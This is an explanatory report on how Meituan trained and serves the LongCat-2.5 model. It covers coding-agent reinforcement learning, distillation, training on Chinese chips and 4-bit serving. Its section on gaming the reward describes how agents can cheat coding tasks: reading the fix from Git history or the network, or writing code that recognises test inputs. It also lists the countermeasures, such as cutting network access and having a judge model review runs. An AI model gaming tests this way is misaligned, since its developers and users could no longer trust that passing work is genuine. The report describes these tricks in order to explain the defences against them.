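Developers who can't put a recording online could extract the important frames and send them to LongCat-2.5 as images, with the time of each frame in the text. This may work better than sending the video when a bug shows up in a few frames, because the developer chooses which moments the model receives. The web-address rule applies to Meituan's hosted service. A team that runs the downloaded weights can load video from its own disks if its serving software supports video for this model.

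## How was it trained to carry out long coding tasks?

An agent repairing a large program may take hundreds of steps before a test can show whether the repair works. A model learns little about this kind of work from ordinary text, because people seldom write down every command they try and every error they get. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes such records as extremely scarce.

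Meituan added more records of long tasks to LongCat-2.5's training on long sequences, then used large-scale reinforcement learning, according to the launch statement in IT之家. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in higher-scoring attempts more likely. The most detailed press account, by 智东西, describes the techniques but doesn't name the algorithm or give its settings.

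### From a pull request to a task

智东西 reports that Meituan took coding tasks from public GitHub projects and from real work inside the company. On GitHub, an issue is a bug report or feature request, and a pull request is a proposed code change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. A pull request and its linked issue together contain a problem and a working solution. Meituan filtered the pull requests and their issues, and automatically generated a runnable environment and tests for each one.

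Suppose an issue says that an online shop charges for delivery twice when a customer edits an order. The developer's pull request changes four lines of code and adds a test that edits an order and checks the total. To turn this into a training task, a program can restore the project to its state just before the pull request and install the libraries it needs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. It then runs all the tests twice, before and after applying the developer's fix:

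| Before the fix | After the fix | Use of the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails | Passes | Checks whether an agent solved the problem |
| Passes | Passes | Checks whether an agent broke something else |
| Fails | Fails | None; a library may be missing |
| Passes | Fails | None; even the developer's fix would fail it |

Meituan uses the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests to check that the task is valid. Without a fail-to-pass test, an agent could succeed by doing nothing. In the usual form of this method, the agent gets the issue and the old code but not the pull request. It succeeds if the test for edited orders now passes and the tests that passed before still do. Its solution can be quite different from the developer's.

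Every attempt needs its own sandbox. For LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, Meituan built a system that ran thousands of them in parallel, each with the same basic tools for searching, reading, writing and editing files and running commands. The system prepared and recycled sandboxes in the background so training didn't have to wait for them to start. LongCat-2.5 presumably uses a later version of this system.

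### Repairing the tests

A developer writes a test to check one particular fix, so the test can give the wrong result for a different fix. The shop's new test might call a function that the developer added but the issue doesn't mention. An agent that solves the problem without creating that function would fail, a false negative. The test might also change only the quantity of an item, so a fix that still charges twice when the customer changes the address would pass, a false positive.

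False positives are most harmful on hard tasks. Suppose the model solves a task correctly in 10 of 100 attempts, and the tests wrongly accept a tenth of the other 90. Then 19 attempts are rewarded and 9 of them are wrong, so nearly half of the code the model learns to repeat is bad. If the model had solved the task 80 times, only 2 of the 82 rewarded attempts would have been wrong.

Meituan uses the model's attempts and pass rates during reinforcement learning to relabel and filter tasks. It also analyses false negatives and false positives, and corrects and extends the fail-to-pass tests to cover more of what the task describes, according to 智东西. Using fresh attempts makes sense because a stronger model will find solutions and loopholes that the original developer didn't think of. If every attempt fails, the task could be too hard or the test could be wrong, and reading the rejected code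 helps to tell which.

### Failed runs and office work

Pull requests cover only problems that developers happened to fix. IT之家 reports that Meituan also turns failed runs by real agents into reproducible, verifiable tasks to target its model's own weaknesses.

A record of a failed run has to be made reproducible and verifiable before it can be used as a task. Suppose an agent upgrading a library changes the code but forgets a configuration file, so the program crashes when it starts. Reproducing the task requires the original request and a copy of the project from before the agent began. If the agent used a live website, the task also needs a fixed copy of the site, since the real one may change. To make the task verifiable, a person or program has to write a test, in this case one that starts the upgraded program. Meituan doesn't explain in its launch statement how it automates these steps.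 Writing the test is probably the hardest, because a failed run contains no correct solution to check the test against.

Office tasks usually have no pull request to start from. For LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, Meituan ensured that each task had at least one solution by choosing a solution first and building the task around it. A program generated tools and databases for more than 20 subject areas, with over 60 tools in each, and turned more than 95% of its designs into working tools. It then picked a series of tools that could run one after another, filled the databases with the entries they needed, and wrote a matching task with criteria for judging the result. Meituan may have used something similar for LongCat-2.5, but the launch coverage describes only the coding tasks in this detail.

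### Learning from groups of attempts

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Meituan has the model attempt each task several times, and discards groups of rollouts that all pass or all fail because they produce no gradient, meaning no change to the weights. This suggests a method like group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group. If rᵢ is the reward for rollout i, its advantage is:

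Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts to fix the delivery charge, and two pass. Passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each failing attempt has −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights in the direction:

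Σᵢ Aᵢ × Σₜ ∇ log π(yᵢ,ₜ)

π(yᵢ,ₜ) is the probability the model gave to token t of attempt i, and ∇ is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. The update makes tokens in the two passing attempts more likely and tokens in the six failing ones less likely. It counts only the tokens the model wrote, since the model didn't generate the error messages and file contents that its tools returned.

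If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. Every advantage is also zero if all eight fail. In both cases the method has no differences in reward to compare, even though eight failures may have taken hours of computing.

Tasks therefore can't be too easy or too hard. If the model passes with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of eight contains both passes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is about 90% when p is 25%, but only about 8% when p is 1% or 99%. As the model improves, some tasks become too easy to be useful for training and others stop being too hard, so Meituan needs to keep updating its estimates of the pass rates.

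A weakness of this basic method is that it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent wastes twenty steps reading the wrong files and then fixes the bug, training makes the wasted steps more likely too. This tends to even out over many attempts, because agents also waste steps in attempts that fail. But on long tasks, a single pass or fail gives very little information about hundreds of decisions.

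### Pausing long attempts

Some attempts take far longer than others. If most finish in ten minutes but one runs for three hours, a system that waits for all of them leaves most of its chips idle. Meituan avoids this with partial rollouts. Its training system starts more attempts than a training step needs, pauses the unfinished ones once it has a full batch, and resumes them in the next round.

For example, the system might start 640 attempts for a step that needs 512. When 512 have finished, it updates the weights, pauses the other 128 and carries them over. Discarding those 128 would make the model learn mostly from tasks and methods that finish quickly, which would prepare it poorly for long tasks. The drawback of pausing is that the system has to preserve each sandbox with its half-edited files.

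Meituan adjusts the number of extra attempts according to the tasks' pass rates. For instance, if only 60% of groups contain both passes and failures, the system discards the other 40% and needs about 1.7 times as many groups to fill a batch.

LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 already used asynchronous training, in which generating attempts and updating the weights don't wait for each other. Meituan's system for that model, called DORA, could run up to 32,000 environments at once.

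### Correcting for older versions of the model

By the time a paused attempt resumes, training has changed the model. One version may write the attempt's first thousand tokens and another the next thousand, and all of them are then used to train a third. Such samples are called stale. The update formula above assumes that the current model wrote the attempt, so it gives a biased result when an older version did.

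The usual correction compares the probability of each token under the two versions:

dₜ = log π_now(yₜ) − log π_then(yₜ)

wₜ = exp(dₜ)

Suppose the older version chose a command 20% of the time and the current version would choose it 30% of the time. The command appears less often in the older attempts than it would in new ones, so the correction gives it a weight of 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5.

Multiplied over a long attempt, these weights can become very large. If each of 1,000 tokens is just 1% more likely than before, the whole sequence is about 21,000 times as likely (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). A single attempt with that weight would far outweigh everything else in the batch. Clipping limits the difference dₜ. With a limit of 0.2 in either direction, each weight stays between 0.82 and 1.22, so the command above would get 1.22 instead of 1.5. This leaves a little of the bias but makes training much more stable.

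智东西 reports that Meituan clips the difference between a token's log-probability in sampling and in training, and adjusts each token's contribution according to the accumulated past difference. This could mean accumulated over all earlier tokens in the attempt or over successive versions of the model. Either way, tokens from an attempt that has drifted far from the current model's behaviour would probably count for less.

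The software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model can compute different log-probabilities from identical weights, because they may round numbers differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can change which expert the router selects. IT之家 reports that Meituan says it worked on making the two numerically consistent for this reason.

### Stopping the model from gaming its reward

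Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, including shortcuts. An agent might pass the delivery test by finding and copying the developer's fix, which would teach it to search for answers instead of repairing programs. 智东西 lists several measures against this.

Meituan cuts off the network so that the agent can't look up the pull request on GitHub or download a newer version of the program with the bug already fixed. It also deletes the history kept by Git, the program that records each version of a project. Even after someone restores an earlier version, the copy may still hold later ones, and the agent could display the fix with a single command. File caches can also reveal the fix, for example if they contain compiled code from the run that checked the developer's solution.

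These measures don't stop an agent from writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected total. Meituan therefore has another language model judge the entire run, including the steps that led to the final code. The judge can catch tricks that nobody anticipated, but it can make mistakes, and reinforcement learning will reward any trick it misses. 智东西 gives no figures for how often the judge is right or how much cheating it found.

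A downside of cutting off the network is that an agent trained only offline gets no practice at looking things up in current documentation, as programmers do all the time. Meituan may train that skill in other tasks.

The model also loses reward for repeating the same thoughts or tool calls. This requires some care, because rerunning the same tests is good practice after each change but usually wasteful otherwise.

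To reduce overthinking, Meituan redistributes the reward among successful attempts. Suppose one of the two attempts that passed used 20,000 tokens of reasoning and the other used 60,000. The system could give them rewards of 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1 each. The group's mean stays at 0.25, so both attempts are still well above average, but the shorter one is further above it. (These numbers are illustrative, as Meituan's rule for dividing the reward isn't in the launch coverage.) Unlike a general penalty for length, this method gives failed attempts no benefit for being short, so the model has no incentive to give up early on a hard problem.

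### Training across several harnesses

Harnesses differ in how their tools work. One may require edits that replace an exact passage in a file, another may require a patch that lists added and removed lines, and a third may cut off long error messages. A model trained in only one harness can find the right fix for a bug and still fail in another because it writes the edit in the wrong format.

Meituan mixes different tasks and harnesses during reinforcement learning. According to 智东西, Meituan says this generalises better than the earlier "cold start", the initial training on example runs, which covers only a small number of adapted cases. This is plausible because, if the delivery bug appears in several harnesses, reading the code that calculates the charge helps in more of them than a habit that suits one tool's format.

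Meituan named five harnesses for the preview and had already claimed deep integration with three of them in the LongCat-2.0 model card. Neither the card nor the preview's changelog in IT之家 gives scores for the same tasks in each harness. A more demanding test would use a harness that Meituan left out of training, because the model could do well in the five by learning their particular formats.

Meituan also trained LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 in imperfect environments. It studied the kinds of noise that occur in real use and gradually added more of them to the training tasks. Noise and a change of harness pose a similar problem, since in both cases the model's tools may respond in unfamiliar ways.

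### Combining specialist teachers

Training a model to act as a coding agent, reason mathematically or hold a conversation requires different tasks and kinds of reward, and training for one can make the model worse at another. Meituan has therefore trained separate specialist models since at least September 2025, when its *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) described parallel training for science and mathematics, code, and agent tasks. For LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, it combined such specialists by merging both the models and their data.

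For LongCat-2.5, as for LongCat-2.0, Meituan trained groups of specialist models for agent work, reasoning and interaction, which includes following detailed instructions. Their training also covered safety. Each specialist is a complete model, unlike the small experts inside each layer. Meituan then used the specialists to teach a single student, the model it released, through multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD).

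In ordinary distillation, the student learns to imitate text that a teacher wrote. It gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher makes different ones or none. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself, and the teacher for that subject shows which tokens it would have been more likely to write at each position. If the student opens the wrong file, it can learn from the teacher what to do next.

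The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let cₜ be everything that comes before position t, S the student's probabilities and Tₖ those of the teacher for subject k. For a text of n tokens, the student's loss, in the form most common for on-policy distillation, is:

L = (1/n) Σₜ Σᵥ S(v | cₜ) × log[S(v | cₜ) / Tₖ(v | cₜ)]

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. 智东西 confirms that Meituan uses the full vocabulary. It doesn't specify which model comes first in the divergence, and the order changes the loss somewhat.

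Suppose a test has just failed and only three next tokens are possible:

| Next token | Student | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| read | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| edit | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| finish | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The divergence is 0.50 × log(0.50/0.80) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.15) + 0.20 × log(0.20/0.05) ≈ 0.25, using natural logarithms. With the two models swapped, it would be about 0.20. Training lowers the divergence by making "read" more likely and the other two less likely.

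A version that needs less computation would use only the token that the student happened to write. It would give −0.47 for "read", 0.69 for "edit" or 1.39 for "finish". Averaged over many samples, the result is still 0.25, but any single value can be far from that. The full sum avoids this noise, but the system has to calculate and compare probabilities for the entire vocabulary at each position.

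Distillation also gives far more feedback than the reinforcement learning described above. A group of eight attempts yields eight pass-or-fail results, while a teacher can correct the student at every token. But the student mostly learns skills its teachers already have, so the specialist teachers must acquire them some other way.

杨 reports that Meituan didn't make a separate model for office work, and credits this partly to distillation from several teachers.

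### Making distillation cheaper

Meituan cuts the teacher's replies at fixed intervals. The student starts from the teacher's record up to one of these cuts, called a prefix, and writes only a limited number of tokens from there. This is faster than having the student carry out a complete coding task for each lesson. It also makes the student less likely to end up, after many steps, in a situation so unlike the teacher's own runs that the teacher's advice is poor.

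Many of these prefixes overlap. Suppose a teacher's run is 40,000 tokens long, with a cut after every 1,000 tokens. Processing each of the 40 prefixes separately would mean processing 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 40,000 = 820,000 tokens, even though the run contains only 40,000. Meituan sends prefixes from the same run to the same inference engine, which processes the shared part once and reuses its attention keys and values.

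Tree attention similarly reduces computation in the training step. It treats the teacher's run as the trunk of a tree and the student's continuations as branches. A token in a branch that starts 5,000 tokens into the trunk can use those 5,000 tokens and the earlier part of its own branch, but not the rest of the trunk or any other branch. The system can therefore train on all 40 continuations in one forward and backward pass, which in this example processes 80,000 tokens instead of 860,000.

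Short continuations make the training less on-policy, though. At each cut the student starts again from the teacher's work, so it practises recovering from a mistake only within that continuation. This training doesn't teach it to handle a bad decision it made fifty steps earlier. Reinforcement learning on complete tasks does cover such cases, so it is an important complement to this kind of distillation.

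### Which steps have published ablations?

智东西 describes all the main steps of LongCat-2.5's agent training, including the test repairs, partial rollouts, clipping, measures against gaming, cross-harness training and multi-teacher distillation. It reports no ablations of these steps, that is, no experiments that remove or change one step to find out how much it contributes. The launch statement describes the reuse of failed runs, also without an ablation.

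The closest published comparison is from LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 and covers training before reinforcement learning. Meituan converted tutorials and other texts into sequences of tool calls, generated more examples in working environments, and added exercises in choosing between several possible next steps. It then compared a model trained this way with one trained on its older recipe, using τ²-Bench, a test of agents that use tools and talk to a simulated customer.

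The new recipe gave higher pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A higher pass@k helps reinforcement learning because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts if they all fail. The result is good evidence for including agent records in the earlier training, but the experiment used a model about a third the size of LongCat-2.5 and didn't test the later steps.

Franzen reports that LongCat-2.5 scores much higher than LongCat-2.0 on Meituan's coding benchmarks. Meituan changed several things at once, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed.

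## How was it trained and served on Chinese chips?

Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.5 entirely on Chinese chips, according to 秦. 秦 and 智东西 do not name the chipmaker or give the number of chips in their accounts of the launch blog.

Meituan says it pretrained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips in a little over a month, according to 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026). Coverage of LongCat often mentions this number, but LongCat-2.5 probably started from LongCat-2.0's weights, so its own training could have needed far fewer chips.

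The claim may not cover one small part of the model, the image encoder. LongCat-Next used an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, and if Meituan kept it for LongCat-2.5, Alibaba had already trained that part on hardware it chose itself.

### Signs of Huawei hardware

Meituan did not name its supplier for LongCat-2.0 either, but according to Shen, it wrote on WeChat that it had used the Huawei Collective Communication Library (HCCL) to make training more stable. HCCL moves data between Huawei's Ascend chips, so it would be of little use on another company's chips. 数智前线 reports, without naming a source, that Meituan trained and ran LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Ascend cards. It also calls the LongCat team one of Ascend's largest internet customers.

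Outsiders disagree about which Ascend chip Meituan used. TP Huang, an analyst quoted by TechRadar, thought the hardware was Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Reddit users guessed the older Ascend 910C, according to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026). Tabbit is a web browser made by Meituan, and the article on its site summarizes Meituan's own blog post.

The 910C fits better. A supernode is a group of chips with much faster links to each other than to chips outside the group. According to Tabbit, LongCat-2.0's supernodes have up to 48 machines, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is a supernode of 48 machines with eight 910C chips each. Each 910C contains two processors that software treats as separate devices. Each processor has 64 GB of memory, which is consistent with Meituan's statement that its chips have less than 80 GB. Huawei had also scheduled the Atlas 950 for the end of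 2026, months after Meituan finished training LongCat-2.0.

The only direct link between LongCat-2.5 itself and Huawei is in how the model is served. Techkoll's *Meituan släpper öppna vikter till LongCat-2.5, tränad på kinesiska chip* (2026) reports that Meituan's sample deployment runs on 194 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The article is an AI-written Swedish summary that takes the number from the news site The Decoder. The number may be an error, because servers usually hold 8 or 16 chips and 194 is not a multiple of either.

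No outsider has published an inspection of the training cluster or its logs. China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) reports that Huawei and two other Chinese chipmakers, Moore Threads and MetaX, confirmed that their hardware supports LongCat-2.0. This confirms only that the finished model runs on their chips, not that it was trained on them. Still, the HCCL remark and the size of the supernodes make it very likely that LongCat-2.0 was trained on Ascend hardware, and probable that LongCat-2.5 was too.

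### Why the model doesn't fit on a chip

During training, a chip needs memory for much more than the weights. For every parameter, each training step calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change it. The optimizer, the program that makes the changes, keeps a running average of past gradients called momentum. It also keeps a more precise master copy of the weights, because many changes are too small to register in a 16-bit number.

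Tabbit reports that Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 with an optimizer called Muon, which keeps one running average per parameter. With Muon and the usual number formats, 1.6 trillion parameters would need:

| Stored during training | Bytes per parameter | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 3.2 TB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 3.2 TB |
| Master weights, 32-bit | 4 | 6.4 TB |
| Momentum, 32-bit | 4 | 6.4 TB |
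| All together | 12 | 19.2 TB |

That 19.2 TB fills 240 chips with 80 GB of memory each before the model processes any tokens. Adam, the more common optimizer, keeps a second running average, which would raise the total to 25.6 TB.

The chips also have to store activations, the intermediate results that training uses to calculate gradients. Storing just one vector per token per layer for a million-token sequence takes about 620 GB (1,000,000 tokens × 38 layers × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes). Meituan therefore has to split both the model and the text across many chips.

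A cluster much smaller than 50,000 chips can hold a model this size. The Shenzhen government claims that a Huawei-led team updated all the parameters of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (reported in James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This was post-training, which uses far less data than pretraining.

### Dividing the work inside a supernode

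Chips that share a model constantly exchange data, and the links between supernodes are slow. Meituan therefore arranged the work to keep most of this traffic inside one supernode, according to 智东西. The examples below assume a supernode of 768 devices, which matches a CloudMatrix 384 if each half of a chip counts as a device. Meituan hasn't confirmed that number.

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) splits every layer's parameters into shards and gives each device one shard per layer. When the model reaches a layer, the devices exchange shards to assemble the full layer, use it, and then delete the shards they borrowed. They do this again when they go back through the layers to calculate gradients. FSDP works well for attention and the other parts of the model that every token uses. If LongCat-2.5 has the same dimensions as LongCat-2.0, those parts hold roughly 33 billion parameters in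 total, or about 1.7 GB per layer.

The experts are too big for this, because all the experts in one layer take up about 77 GB, and a device that assembled them would have no memory left for anything else. Expert parallelism leaves each expert where it is, sends each token's vector to the devices that hold its chosen experts, and then returns the results. LongCat-2.0's 768 experts per layer would come to exactly one per device.

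This causes a lot of traffic. A vector of 8,192 two-byte numbers is 16 KB, so sending it to eight experts and back in each of 38 layers moves about 10 MB per token. That adds up to 10 TB for a million tokens, not counting the gradients.

Context parallelism divides a long text across devices. With 768 devices, each would process about 1,300 tokens of a million-token sequence. To compute attention, the devices also have to share their keys and values.

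智东西 reports that Meituan makes its FSDP and expert-parallel groups the same size as a supernode, and its context-parallel groups no larger than that. Larger groups would spread the memory load further, but some of the traffic in every layer would then have to cross the slow links between supernodes.

### Double sharding, vocabulary tables and busy experts

A large cluster contains many supernodes, each with its own copy of the model and share of the training data. With FSDP alone, every supernode would also hold all the master weights and momentum. These total 12.8 TB and would take up 16.7 GB on each of 768 devices.

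Meituan's double sharding also spreads the master weights and optimizer state across supernodes. With eight supernodes, each device would hold 2.1 GB of them instead of 16.7 GB. The 16-bit weights are sharded only within each supernode because every layer uses them. The optimizer uses the master weights only once per training step, after the gradients are ready, so the slow links between supernodes matter much less for them.

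Meituan also shards the vocabulary tables. The largest of these, the N-gram tables, hold 135 billion parameters in LongCat-2.0 and take 270 GB at two bytes per parameter. Meituan shards the output layer too, which scores every token in the vocabulary as the possible next token. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the scores alone for 10,000 positions would take 5 GB as 32-bit numbers.

Expert parallelism slows down when the router sends many tokens to the same expert. Suppose most experts in a layer receive 1,000 tokens and one receives 3,000. The device with the overloaded expert takes longer, and the others have to wait for it. Meituan uses a method called MoonEP to copy overloaded experts to other devices. In this example, three copies could process 1,000 tokens each.

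Copying an expert of the size used in LongCat-2.0 takes about 100 MB in each layer, and the system has to combine the gradients from all the copies afterwards. Meituan therefore starts copying only when the imbalance passes a set threshold.

### What the 86% gain is worth

With all these changes, each chip processed 86% more data in the same time than with the baseline, distributed data parallelism (DDP), according to 秦 and 智东西's reports on Meituan's blog. The test used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, on long sequences. It didn't cover pretraining on shorter texts or reinforcement learning, where generating the model's attempts can take most of the time.

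The baseline is hard to interpret. In plain DDP, each chip holds a complete copy of the model, and the chips average their gradients after each step. That is impossible here because a complete copy with its optimizer state needs 19.2 TB, so Meituan's baseline must have divided the model some other way and used DDP for only part of the work.

The 86% gain is impressive if the baseline was the system Meituan had tuned for LongCat-2.0, which Tabbit reports combined data parallelism with five other ways of dividing the work. If Meituan chose a simpler setup for comparison, any experienced team may have been able to get most of the gain from standard sharding. Either way, the figure doesn't compare Chinese chips with Nvidia's, because both setups ran on the same hardware.

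### Keeping a large cluster running

On Nvidia chips, developers can usually start from fast, well-tested routines for basic calculations. 数智前线 reports that Meituan had to write its own for embeddings, attention and experts, and that it rewrote several basic ones to make them more accurate.

Breakdowns are routine at this scale. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 would have about 27 failures a day. For LongCat-2.0, Meituan made the system recover automatically and continue with more or fewer chips. When that model came out, 杨 reported Meituan's claim that this and better handling of HCCL errors had cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%.

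A chip that keeps running but gives wrong answers is harder to catch. Repeating a calculation exposes the fault only if healthy chips always give identical results, but rounding can change a sum when the numbers are added in a different order. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Meituan wrote deterministic routines that always add in the same order, so any difference between two runs points to a fault. Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint during LongCat-2.0's pretraining.

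These accounts describe LongCat-2.0. Meituan presumably kept most of this software for LongCat-2.5, since the new model is the same size and was also trained on Chinese chips.

### Serving the finished model

The model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation. In decoding, it generates one token at a time. For each token, the chips read many weights from memory but do little calculation with them, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can generate text.

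For LongCat-2.0, Meituan runs the two stages on separate machines and sends the attention keys and values from one to the other, layer by layer. According to Tabbit, Meituan also reduces waiting by bundling many small operations into one large one and loading weights into a chip's fast cache shortly before they are needed. These methods should work equally well for LongCat-2.5. Its main addition in serving is W4A4, which means 4-bit weights (W) and 4-bit activations (A). Meituan applies W4A4 to the experts, which hold most of the parameters.

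### How 4-bit numbers work

Like the image tokenizer, W4A4 uses quantization, but its allowed values are evenly spaced numbers. Four bits allow 16 whole numbers, from −8 to 7. The system divides a group of values by a shared scale, rounds the results to whole numbers, and multiplies by the scale again later. The scale is often the largest absolute value in the group divided by 7.

With a scale of 0.1, the values 0.7, −0.3, 0.12 and −0.52 become the codes 7, −3, 1 and −5. These convert back to 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.5, so the largest error is 0.02.

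If 0.7 is replaced with 7.0, the scale becomes 1, and the codes and restored values are both 7, 0, 0 and −1. The outlier causes two of the other three numbers to round to zero and nearly doubles the third. With 8 bits, there are 256 codes, so the same outlier causes much less error. Activations in large language models often contain such outliers, so they are harder to represent accurately in 4 bits than weights are.

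杨 reports that Meituan uses FlatQuant, a method that learns to transform the values before rounding. If x is the activation vector, W the weight matrix and P an invertible matrix, then:

xW = (xP)(P⁻¹W)

The two sides are equal before rounding but not after. A good P spreads out the outliers so that both factors can be rounded with less error. FlatQuant learns P from sample data by reducing the error in the layer's output.

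Suppose x = (8, 0.5). Direct 4-bit rounding gives (8, 0) and loses the second number. Replacing the two numbers with their sum and difference first gives (8.5, 7.5), which are similar in size and round to about (8.5, 7.29). Taking half the sum and half the difference of these rounded values reverses the transformation and gives about (7.89, 0.61). The second number's error falls from 0.5 to 0.11. The first number is now also off by 0.11, but the overall error is much smaller.

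Meituan can calculate P⁻¹W once, before serving the model. Because the weights then already contain P⁻¹, the model doesn't have to transform the activations back, and the only extra work for each token is multiplying by P.

### Speed and quality at 4 bits

Meituan compared W4A4 with an 8-bit version of the model (W8A8) in a load test on its online service. 秦 gives the results:

| Measure | W4A4 compared with W8A8 |
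| --- | --- |
| Throughput, reading prompts | about 40% higher |
| Throughput, writing answers | about 40% higher |
| Wait for the first token | about 16% shorter |
| Time for each later token | about 20% shorter |

Throughput counts tokens across all users, while the other two measures describe one user's experience. If the 8-bit version took 2 seconds to start and 50 milliseconds per token, a 1,000-token answer would take 52 seconds. The 4-bit version would take about 42 seconds.

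Halving the bits doesn't double the speed, because only the experts use 4-bit numbers and the chips still spend time on attention and on sending tokens to each other. The 8-bit baseline is fair, since many companies serve their models at 8 bits and Meituan released LongCat-2.0 in 8-bit formats.

There is much less evidence on quality. 秦 reports performance comparable to the unquantized model on the tasks Meituan tested, and 杨 says the two are "basically" level. Neither gives scores or names the tasks. A small loss could matter more in coding than in short answers, because an agent can make hundreds of decisions and any of them could go wrong. Running one long coding benchmark at both precisions would resolve most of this uncertainty.

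### What it means for US export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *The Next Web*, in *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*, described LongCat-2.0 as a milestone aimed at those controls. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) called it the largest model yet trained entirely on Chinese-made chips.

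If Meituan's account is accurate, the controls have not stopped a Chinese company from training a very large model without Nvidia's chips. Caixin's *美团迭代国产芯片训练模型 模型主要服务公司主业* (2026) notes that LongCat-2.5 falls between two models Anthropic released in May and July 2026 on Meituan's own benchmarks. That would put it a few months behind Anthropic.

Other Chinese companies have had similar results at smaller scales. 数智前线 reports that iFlytek trained its Spark models on Ascend chips and that Baidu trained versions of its Ernie model on its own Kunlun chips. Serving models on domestic chips is even more common. DeepSeek has released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

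The controls may still make training much more expensive. Meituan hasn't published what it paid, but its figures for LongCat-2.0 allow a rough estimate of how much work each chip did. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. 杨 reports a rate of a trillion tokens a day. With 48 billion active parameters and 50,000 chips, each chip would perform about 67 trillion useful operations per second.

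DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 2.7 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The same formula gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, five times the figure for Meituan's chips. The comparison is crude because the formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, DeepSeek used faster 8-bit arithmetic for much of its training, and Meituan may not have used all its chips at once. But a gap of that size would mean buying and powering several times as many chips for the same training run.

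Training on Chinese chips can also take many engineers. When iFlytek began training on Ascend chips in 2023, Huawei assigned several hundred people to help, and more than a thousand at the peak, 数智前线 reports. According to Shen, DeepSeek used domestic chips only to serve its V4-pro model, not to pretrain it. 数智前线 suggests that DeepSeek was trying to save time, while Meituan cared more about a secure supply.

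One successful training run doesn't show how many such chips China can make. Meituan had access to 50,000, but smaller companies may not. A "domestic" chip can also contain imported memory or a processor made abroad, so tighter controls on those parts could still limit supply.

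## How well does it combine visual judgment with coding?

A model can read images well and write code well and still fail at tasks that need both, such as visual coding, which means writing or repairing software based on what an image or a rendered page shows. Franzen thinks the best reason to try LongCat-2.5 is a task of this kind, in which a developer gives an agent a screenshot of a broken checkout page and the agent finds the responsible components in the project's code, proposes a patch and checks the result in a browser.

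### Where the checkout repair can fail

Suppose the order summary covers half of the "Pay" button on narrow screens. The agent first has to notice the overlap. A model that reads all the text on the page correctly can still miss it, and the image tokenizer may drop a fault that is only a few pixels wide. A screenshot also doesn't show how the page should look. An overlap is obviously wrong, but the agent needs the design to know that a button is an outdated shade of green.

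Next, the agent has to find the code that causes the problem shown in the picture. Searching the project for the word "Pay" is a good start, but the label may be in a translation file, and the cause may be a style rule elsewhere that sets the width of the summary.

The patch can then remove the symptom without fixing the cause. The agent could bring the button to the front, where it would cover the last line of the order, or give the summary a fixed height that fits this order but not one with ten items. Either patch might look fine in a new screenshot.

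The agent needs a browser in its harness to check its work. It has to put something in the basket, go to the checkout and set the window to the width where the fault appeared, because the page looked fine at full width. A model that missed a small overlap in the first screenshot may well miss it again when checking the final one.

An agent that got each of these four steps right 90% of the time would repair about 66% of such faults (0.9⁴), if the steps were independent. A reliable final check would raise that figure, because the agent could try again.

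Meituan reports scores on two visual coding benchmarks, Vision2Web and 3DCodeBench. In both, the model builds something new, so neither tests the search through existing code. SWE-Bench Multimodal is closer to the checkout example. It has 617 tasks about fixing reported issues, according to the benchmark comparison in *Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026).

### Vision2Web: building a website from pictures

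He and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University or the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI, made 193 tasks out of real websites. The tasks come in three levels:

- **Static pages (100 tasks).** The model gets pictures of one page on a desktop, a tablet and a phone, and writes a page that matches all three.
- **Interactive front ends (66 tasks).** It gets about six pictures of different pages and a text on how they connect, and builds a site that people can click through.
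- **Full-stack websites (27 tasks).** It gets eight or nine pictures and a longer requirements document, and also has to build the parts behind the pages, such as accounts and a database.

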